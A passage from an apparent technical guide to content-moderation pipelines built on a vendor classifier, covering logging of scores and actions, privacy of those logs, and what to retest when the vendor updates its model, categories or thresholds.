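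| all scores and thresholds | "harassment" 0.46, threshold 0.5, and the other twelve |
| labels before and after the repair | "harassment" added because of "harassment/threatening" |
| version of the rules and every rule that ran | threat rule and suicidal-intent rule |
| actions chosen and whether each succeeded | message blocked, crisis help shown, review opened |
| later changes, with time and reason | reviewer confirmed the threat at 14:20 |

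The log should include scores below the threshold because they show near misses. It is just as important to record whether each action succeeded, since a pipeline can correctly select crisis help while the service that displays it is down.

If the scores are stored, a developer can run new rules on last month's scores and list every message whose action would change, without calling the classifier again or reading the messages. The log still contains sensitive information about users, such as which of them may be suicidal, so the company should restrict access and delete records it no longer needs.

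### When the vendor changes the classifier

OpenAI's warning about recalibration applies to any application that requests "omni-moderation-latest", because the scores it receives may change even when its own code does not. If an update lowered the invented message's threat score from 0.62 to 0.48, "harassment/threatening" would count as absent at a threshold of 0.5. The repair would no longer add "harassment", and the reviewer might look only for a suicide plan.

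Different changes call for different checks:

| Change | What to rerun |
|---|---|
| new version of the model | a fixed set of test messages through the whole pipeline, and the calibration of each threshold |
| new category | the list of expected labels, the implications, the severity order and the table of actions, then all four rule tests |
| new definition of a category | the implications and the correct labels for the test messages |
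| new rules or thresholds | all four rule tests, then the logged scores |

The fixed test messages should include the rare, serious cases and some that need several actions. Comparing actions is more useful than comparing scores, because a score can change a lot without crossing a threshold, or cross one after changing by only 0.01. Running the set daily would also reveal updates the vendor hadn't announced.

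If the classifier is a language model, developers may need to run each test message more than once. In *BELLS-O*, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b flagged an average of 74.6 of 100 hate speech prompts over five runs, so its answers must have varied between runs. With only one run per message, a developer could mistake such variation for the effect of an update.

A new label can also disrupt rules that never mention it. If a vendor adds a label for weapons, its classifier may stop labeling some requests for guns as "violence". A rule that depends on the "violence" label would then miss them, even though the classifier had become more precise. Until someone chooses an action for the new label, the pipeline can treat it as unknown and send requests with that label to a human reviewer.
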